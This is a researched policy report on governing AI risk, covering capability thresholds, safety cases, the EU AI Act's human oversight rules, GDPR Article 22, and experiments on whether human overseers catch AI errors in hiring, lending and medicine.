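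Developers already use such thresholds but define them differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks covers models that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", among other abilities. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model adds enough expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, and that Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used for help with biological weapons, are not quantitative enough to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework containing Google DeepMind's cyber threshold 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework never defines "severe harm".

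A capability threshold also needs a safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, a regulator might require the safeguards once it can complete 40%, because testers may miss some of its abilities and later improvements may add more. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires such margins but that developers often leave them out.

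They also criticise the widespread use of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is the latest rival model, total danger can rise without any developer exceeding the limit. Suppose each of ten successive models makes a certain attack 10% more likely than the one before. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little, but the attack would have become about 2.6 times as likely. The U.S. House of Representatives bill partly guards against this. It excuses a model for giving out information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the only other source is another general-purpose model.

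### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The developer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute.

For a model with dangerous biological knowledge, the main claim might be that releasing it through a website would not materially help anyone cause an epidemic. That could depend on three smaller claims:

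- The filters block dangerous requests, because skilled testers spent 500 hours on them and found no reliable way through.
- Thieves cannot easily steal the model and remove the filters, because outside specialists tried to break in and failed.
- The developer can repair a new weakness before anyone exploits it, because it fixed the last five within a day.

A regulator could accept the first claim and still refuse the release because five repairs are too few to support the last claim. Setting out the claims separately is more informative than a test score because it shows which assumption would have to fail for people to get hurt. Inspectors could also check after release whether repairs still take less than a day.

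But the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence. A related problem undermined the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. A regulator should therefore pay someone to look for flaws in each safety case. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as quickly as frontier AI. A safety case also has to show that the system is acceptably safe, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

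### Who should decide?

The Federal Aviation Administration, not aircraft makers, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures in US aviation. For AI, companies make much of this decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would identify their own risk thresholds, although licensed evaluators would judge the largest developers against the benefit test. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in late 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Many worried that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

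Technical experts know what the tests can detect and can revise a threshold faster than a legislature. But being good at estimating a 1% risk gives them no special authority to say whether other people should bear it. Many AI experts also work for the developers or depend on them for money or access to models.

Legislators have a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since voters can remove them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. It calls for public deliberation, which it says no major jurisdiction has begun, and names emergency triage as a use on which society has no established view. But politicians may prefer to avoid the question, because a law that allows only "acceptable" risk is much easier to vote for than one that states an acceptable number of deaths.

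Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that decisions about acceptable risk are legitimate only if the people exposed to the risk have input. Those people can say which harms matter most to them. A hospital, for example, could ask a panel of patients how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case of sepsis. Consulting the people at risk is harder for an engineered epidemic, which would endanger nearly everyone, including billions of people who have no vote in the country that approved the model.

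These roles can be combined. A legislature could set the highest tolerable chance of a catastrophe, and an expert agency could turn that limit into capability thresholds and update them. Patients and job applicants could advise on the trade-offs in tools that affect them. The legislature would also have to say what happens when the experts disagree. If their estimates of a model's chance of causing a catastrophe range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 could forbid or permit the model, depending on whose estimate is used.

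## What does the law ask for when it requires human oversight, and why?

Some risk remains under any safety standard a legislature chooses, and many AI laws rely on people to deal with it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that this oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. Other laws give people a right to have a human decide, or specify which profession must make a decision.

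### Approving, watching and reviewing

Human oversight is usually called "human in the loop", but the phrase can describe very different jobs. In a hospital that uses a triage tool to rank patients by urgency, a nurse could approve each patient's rank before it takes effect. Or the ranks could take effect at once while a senior nurse watches the queue and moves any patient the tool has misplaced, which engineers often call "human on the loop". Or a manager could decide what the tool is for and how many missed emergencies are tolerable, then compare its rankings with patients' outcomes every month. An EU expert group called a similar role "human in command" in 2019.

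*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that wait for a person's instruction from those that act unless somebody halts them. When nurses are busy, patients wait if a nurse must approve each rank, but the tool's mistakes go uncorrected if a nurse only watches the queue. A monthly review comes too late for a patient the tool has already harmed, but it might reveal that the tool underrates elderly patients, which a nurse who sees one patient at a time could easily miss. Approval takes the most labour. With 200 patients a day and two minutes per check, nurses would spend almost seven hours a day confirming ranks.

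### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer can build the means of oversight into the system, tell the deployer what to arrange, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists five abilities the overseer should have, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the CV-screening tool, the overseer would be a recruiter.

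The recruiter must be able to understand what the tool can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves strangely. She should know, for example, if the developer tested it only on office jobs. Understanding the tool is harder if the developer built it on another firm's general-purpose model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that if information is missing at the start of this supply chain, the employer may struggle to oversee the finished tool.

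The recruiter must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. Experiments can test whether awareness helps people resist the bias. A developer might try to meet this requirement by showing a warning on the screen, or by hiding the tool's score until the recruiter has recorded her own opinion, which would do more to make her think.

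The next ability is to interpret the system's output correctly. A score of 72 could mean that the applicant ranks above 72% of the others, or that she has a 72% chance of passing an interview. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that systems also show a confidence level for a result and give a clear reason for the result.

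The recruiter must be free to ignore, override or reverse the tool's output in any particular case. The screen's design can weaken this freedom. If accepting a score takes one click but rejecting it takes a page of written reasons, a tired recruiter will accept more scores than she should.

Finally, she must be able to intervene or stop the system, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A CV tool can stop scoring and leave the applications for a person to read. Stopping a system that controls a city's gas supply requires much more planning, and AI agents that act on their own raise further difficulties.

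Article 14 does not specify whether oversight means approval, monitoring or later review. The recruiter must be able to override a score but need not look at every one. An employer could therefore let the tool reject thousands of applicants while she only monitors it, unless another law forbids this.

### The deployer's duty and the two-person check

Even a well-designed system can't be overseen properly by someone without training, so Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also suspend a system and alert its developer and the authorities if using it as instructed may create a serious risk.

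In practice, overseers often lack authority. The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. It also cites the algorithm that England's exams regulator used in 2020 to standardise grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

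The Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. A recruiter responsible for 5,000 applications in an eight-hour day would have under six seconds for each. She might have the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires, but an inspector could reasonably conclude that she lacked the necessary support.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to match faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The reason is that a wrong match can have serious consequences, according to the rule's recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the recital, both people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

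If each person misses 10% of wrong matches and they judge independently, both will miss only 1%. But if the second person sees the first one's answer and tends to agree, the figure could stay close to 10%, so it matters that the law requires them to check "separately". EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, border control, migration and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty. Police still may not make a decision that harms a person's legal position solely because a system identified them in recorded footage.

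### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

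An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA outlined its method to her but would not disclose the factors it used or their weights. It said lenders, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions.

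The CJEU ruled that producing SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision, because banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Otherwise, both companies might have avoided explaining the refusal, SCHUFA because it had not made the decision and the lender because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also said that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never invokes it.

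As a post on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. If recruiters reject 99 of every 100 applicants who get a low score from the CV tool, a court might similarly treat the score as the decision. But frequent agreement is imperfect evidence, because people should usually agree with an accurate tool, so it would also help to know whether the recruiters had the time and information to disagree. The EDPS suggests that deployers should treat a system as automated whenever its operators rely heavily on its recommendations. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who made the final decisions about suspects but frequently followed an algorithm's rating of their risk of reoffending.

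Article 22 may change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, criticised a European Commission proposal to weaken it. An April draft, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use, because a company would not have to show that only a computer could have made the decision. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the GDPR changes in October, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

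### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring, loan assessment and healthcare. Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the statute does not list what the overseer must be able to do. It leaves more for regulators to settle in guidance, so they can adapt the duty to each industry more easily, but companies have less detail to work from when they design products.

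Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers can use AI to help review requests for treatment, but software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues must make that decision, considering the patient's own history and circumstances.

But a doctor can sign a refusal without thinking about it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials, which Cigna disputed. California's law sets no minimum time, but a doctor could hardly consider a patient's history in one second.

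### What is the person for?

Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give two reasons for oversight besides correcting errors and bias. It can keep a person responsible for the outcome, and it can bring empathy into the decision. They give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability or is caring for siblings. A law can give that student a hearing, though it cannot make anyone empathetic. Human involvement can also preserve an organisation's ability to reverse course if it regrets adopting a system.

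These reasons call for different people with different powers, as the example of a health insurer shows.

| Reason for oversight | Who could do it at a health insurer | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | A doctor who reviews each refusal before it takes effect | Enough time, the full medical file and a chance to form an opinion before seeing the software's answer |
| Keeping someone answerable | The executive who chose the software | Records of its results and the power to change or withdraw it |
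| Giving the patient a hearing | A reviewer who hears appeals | The power to overturn a refusal and a duty to explain the result |
| Keeping the power to reverse course | Managers and staff who can handle claims without the software | Practice, spare capacity and a contract that lets the insurer leave |

Only the reviewing doctor has to spot errors without help. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 200 patients a month and the doctors catch 50 of the mistakes. If 60 of the other 150 patients appeal and 40 win, the hearings raise the number of corrected cases from 50 to 90. The person hearing an appeal may be no better at finding errors than the doctors, but the patient can point out what is missing from the file. The executive can answer for the results without reading any files, and 40 successful appeals a month may be reason enough to withdraw the software.

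These benefits still depend on someone eventually discovering the mistakes. In the example, 110 patients never get a correction, and some may be too ill to appeal or unaware that they can. Appeals also come too late for a patient who needs treatment that day. For urgent or irreversible decisions, the law therefore has to rely more on preventing errors.

The AI Act serves some of these purposes better than others. Its override and stop requirements help an organisation catch and reverse errors, while Article 22 of the GDPR does more to ensure that people are heard. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act supports the aims they identify only to a degree, partly because it lacks provisions on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last.

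### When the overseer takes the blame

Holding a person answerable can be unfair if they had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber settled with the family and faced no criminal charge. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving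 and reduced the crew from two people to one.

The lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the driver became a "liability sponge" for a badly designed system. She was partly to blame, since an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time. But Uber could have foreseen that a person with nothing to do for hours would stop watching, and it was in a much better position to prevent that.

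Htin describes a similar trap for social workers who use algorithms to assess families. People will blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a child dies, or for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates. Wilson and colleagues cite a broader criticism by the researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm.

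The AI Act's fines apply to companies and other organisations that develop or deploy AI, so an individual recruiter would not have to pay them. But the privacy professionals' association IAPP notes in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that how closely people followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, but a negligent doctor can still lose her licence or go to prison.

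Htin wants to change what courts expect of each party. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*. Suppose an AI tool misreads one scan in 1,000 and each error costs $100,000. The expected loss is $100 per scan, so omitting a $30 check by a doctor looks negligent.

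But if the tool relies on patterns that doctors cannot see, the check might catch only a tenth of the errors and save $10. A $5 feature that warns when a scan is unlike the training data would prevent half the errors and save $50. Blaming the doctor for missing an error makes little sense when the developer could have prevented it more cheaply.

Under Htin's proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it appointed an overseer without designing the work around what people can do. It might have to require judges to write down their reasoning before they see a risk score, or train staff on examples of the system failing. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that its developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk management standard. Both the developer and the deployer would have to monitor the system and report failures.

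This proposal would move much of the burden to the companies that can reduce the danger. Its weak point is the defence for developers, because a developer can follow a management standard and still sell a system that nobody can oversee. Htin names ISO/IEC 42001 as one such standard, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management rules. The proposal also doesn't directly protect the overseer. A legislature could add a rule that employees are not at fault for missing an error if their employer gave them no reasonable chance to catch it.

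## Do human overseers catch the machine's errors?

An overseer makes an AI system's decisions more accurate only if she catches more errors than she introduces. Suppose an AI tool makes 10,000 recommendations, 3% of them wrong, and a person checks each one. She catches 40% of the 300 errors, which leaves 180. She also overrules 5% of the 9,700 correct recommendations, which adds 485 errors. The total is 665, more than twice the 300 there would have been without her.

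If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of errors the overseer catches and *f* the share of correct recommendations she overrules, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*). Her check reduces errors only when *ec* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*). With the figures above, that requires a tool that is wrong more than 11% of the time. If it were wrong 20% of the time, the same overseer would cut the errors from 2,000 to 1,600. An overseer who reduces errors with a poor tool can therefore increase them once the developer improves it. To reduce errors with the tool that is wrong 3% of the time, she could overrule no more than about one in 80 correct recommendations.

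This counts every error equally, which is often wrong. The overseer in the example introduces about four errors for each one she catches, so she would still be worth having if the errors she caught were more than four times as harmful as the ones she introduced. That might be true in an emergency department, since missing a case of sepsis is much worse than seeing a patient with a sprained wrist too early. A hospital could let nurses raise a patient's rank freely but require a second opinion before they lower it.

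### What oversight policies assume

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a computer, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. All 41 assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, but Green concluded that most research contradicts this.

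The research he cites shows people making both kinds of mistake. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial. Any one of these decisions is hard to prove wrong, because a defendant in jail cannot show that he would have returned to court. But judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, which is stronger evidence that their discretion introduced bias.

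### Following a discriminatory AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a European Commission experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, to test whether professionals would resist an AI that discriminates. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

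About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a bias against women. The fair AI did not remove the bias based on nationality.

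Even when an AI rated one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good, which is the opposite of automation bias. The generic AI's weak influence was still enough to change which sex the professionals favoured.

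The experiment paid people for picking strong performers and not for being fair, so it may understate what recruiters could do if their employer told them to look for discrimination. But many employers offer the same incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Researchers can measure oversight more exactly in medicine, because doctors often find out later what was wrong with a patient. In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked the same 200 scans for a torn knee ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. The correct answers came from surgery or a panel of senior specialists.

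The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. In the 8,000 readings with AI, correct advice led clinicians to fix 833 mistakes they had made alone, while wrong advice led them to change 132 correct answers to wrong ones. Those 132 made up almost half of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with the AI. The AI was least likely to sway specialists in sports medicine and most likely to sway general orthopaedic surgeons.

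The researchers presented this as a warning about automation bias, but their figures also show successful oversight. The AI alone was right about 91% of the time, so the clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. The table scales the results to 10,000 recommendations and compares them with the example above.

| | Overseer in the example | Clinicians reading knee scans |
|---|---|---|
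| Wrong recommendations from the AI | 300 | 910 |
| Errors the overseer catches | 120 | 610 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly overruled | 485 | 60 |
| Errors that remain | 665 | 360 |

The clinicians did well partly because their mistakes differed from the AI's. On the scans that the AI got wrong, they were right about 77% of the time without the AI's answer. Seeing the wrong answer reduced this to about 67%. They could also read each patient's medical history, whereas the AI had learned from scans.

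Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and told them not to trust the AI when its confidence was low. Wrong advice still did the most damage in a range where the AI's stated confidence was only 25%. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, so a hospital will learn little by asking its staff whether they suffer from automation bias. The test was also easier than clinical work, since the clinicians had one injury to look for and no patient waiting.

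Other doctors have done much worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These figures show how quickly a run of good advice can make people less careful, but they do not predict how doctors would respond to a real product, because the researchers invented the suggestions.

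### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI and the two together did the same task. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The results are in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

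Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, also cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often buy an AI tool precisely because it is better than their staff.

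The pattern is the same with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included how the AI performed alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

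These averages are indirect evidence about oversight, because someone who uses a chatbot to draft a report is not necessarily overseeing it. The results also varied widely between experiments, and averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. An overseer who makes a system slightly less accurate overall could still be valuable if she reliably stops the few errors that would kill someone. The averages undermine the assumption that adding a person to an accurate system always makes it safer, but they cannot justify removing doctors from a particular hospital.

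The first figure, which compares people using AI with people alone, suggests that staff at a hospital that would otherwise have no AI may do better with the tool, even if they catch few of its errors. The second figure is more relevant to a hospital choosing between a supervised tool and an automatic one.

### Two successes

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across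 different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

Radiologists who read mammograms with AI had 44% less reading to do but found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, with no significant rise in false alarms (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*). Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76, but the difference could be due to chance (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026).

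The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. Its success may owe more to how the hospital divided the work than to radiologists catching errors. A radiologist examined every mammogram, and the AI directed a second radiologist to the most suspicious ones. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

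Human oversight also succeeded in child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, an algorithm estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years, and staff decide whether to investigate. Green, despite his general pessimism, cites a 2020 evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, probably in part because they could compare the score with the report itself. County policy also gave supervisors full discretion over the decision.

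### What overseers need

Independent information seems to help overseers most in catching errors. The knee specialists had medical histories, and the child-welfare staff had the caller's account. Someone who sees only the AI's answer, or only the data the AI has already used, can catch its errors only by doing the same task better.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in this weaker position by giving 192 participants questions that were hard for non-experts and a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Reading the AI's arguments for both possible answers helped participants when the AI was wrong, but did not help overall. In a second study, people who checked the AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that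 its participants probably succeeded because they knew things the AI did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and today's models are far better than the one they tested.

Overseers also need enough time and a sensible way to use it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of experts to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge. A recruiter could do the same with CVs, but only if the developer tells her where the tool is weak.

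Training helps but doesn't solve the problem. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave chatbot advice to 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI. Those who got sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those who got some flawed advice scored 73.3%. Explanations can make matters worse. In an experiment described in RSNA's *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, doctors trusted the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right, when its explanations pointed to particular parts of an image. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was only 23.6%.

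Feedback should help people learn when to trust a tool, and participants in the Commission's experiment complained that they had none. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is easier in medicine than in hiring, because a radiologist can learn that a patient she cleared later developed cancer, while a recruiter never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

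Noticing an error helps only if the overseer can act on it. According to earlier research cited by Faas and colleagues, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own state (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. The AI Act covers power and knowledge fairly well, but motivation depends more on the employer. If a recruiter's manager praises her for speed and questions every override, she will soon stop overriding the system.

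### Testing the overseer before sale

Before a product goes on sale, a regulator could require evidence that human oversight of it works. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine recommended making randomised trials part of the conformity assessment. If people could not correct a system's biases, the developer would have to change the system before anyone used it. The final Act does not require such a trial.

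A developer could randomly assign recruiters to work with or without the CV-screening tool. Some applications would be identical except for the applicant's sex, and the tool would unfairly mark down a known share of the women. The trial would measure how many of these errors the recruiters caught, how often they overruled sound scores, and how their decisions compared with the tool's scores alone. The recruiters would need a realistic workload, because someone with ten minutes per application may catch errors that she would miss in six seconds. People also tend to be more careful when they know somebody is testing them, so recruiters would probably perform worse in practice.

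Trials could also compare different ways of presenting the advice. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better after making their own preliminary decision. The knee researchers proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead than to help. They estimated that hiding it for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 42% of the cases in which the AI turned a correct answer into a wrong one, while losing only 3% of its useful corrections. Total mistakes would have fallen by only 9%, and the researchers calculated these figures from existing answers, not a new test. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding advice helped when the person was better than the AI, but showing all of it was better when the AI was the stronger of the two.

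A law should not prescribe any one of these techniques yet. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that earlier reviews mostly recommended remedies without bringing together evidence on whether those remedies worked. Requiring a result, such as fewer serious errors than the tool makes alone, would let developers use whichever technique proves best.

### Planted errors

A trial before sale cannot show whether overseers stay alert for years. Airports deal with a similar problem by occasionally adding the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then telling the screener whether she spotted it. A deployer could plant false recommendations in the same way. Otherwise, it may never learn about the machine's errors that the overseer missed. If it planted four a day for 25 days and she caught 40 of the 100, her true catch rate for errors of that kind would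 probably be between 30% and 50%.

Errors planted to test overseers have to resemble real ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category, which made the errors plausible but not obvious. A deployer that planted only absurd errors would overestimate how well its overseers catch real ones. The deployer would also need to withdraw each planted error before it could affect a patient or applicant. Planted errors also do not show how often overseers overrule good advice.

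Counting overrides is a poor way to measure whether overseers catch errors. Some official guidance treats a decision as automated if people almost never disagree with the computer, which gives organisations a reason to encourage disagreement. But if a tool is wrong 3% of the time and the overseer has to override 5% of its recommendations, she will override 500 of every 10,000. At least 200 of those overrides will be mistakes, even if she catches all 300 errors.

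### Making the institution answer first

Green's proposal for institutional oversight would put the main burden on the agency that wants to use an algorithm, which would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how reliable the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself, while an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that require a lot of discretion. In cases between these, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

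Under Green's proposal, an agency that planned to rely on people to oversee an algorithm would have to show by experiment that they could oversee it effectively, and then keep monitoring them. The public or an elected body would review the agency's case before it could use the algorithm. Green models this review on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

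An overseer prevents the most errors when a system is terrible, but an agency should not be using a terrible system. Detroit's police chief admitted that his department's facial recognition was wrong 96% of the time. An overseer who caught 40% of those errors would prevent thousands of false matches in every 10,000 results, yet more than half of the results would still be wrong. Green's process addresses this problem because it would have required the department to defend the system itself before citing the detectives who were supposed to check it.

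Under this process, a council could approve an unfair system because most voters would never be subject to it. The process would also be slow, which could delay useful tools. The knee-scan AI improved clinicians' accuracy even though it sometimes misled them, so the agency's case should compare a new tool with current practice as well as with perfection. Green designed the process for government, and a private employer that buys a CV-screening tool does not answer to a city council. To scrutinize private employers in a similar way, a legislature would have to give a regulator the power to demand the evidence and refuse permission.

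## Can people oversee AI agents that act by themselves?

Most human oversight requirements are written for AI systems that give advice, which a person then decides whether to follow. An AI agent acts on its own, sometimes thousands of times a day. If an agent takes 2,000 actions in a day and a person spends 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals take more than eight hours.

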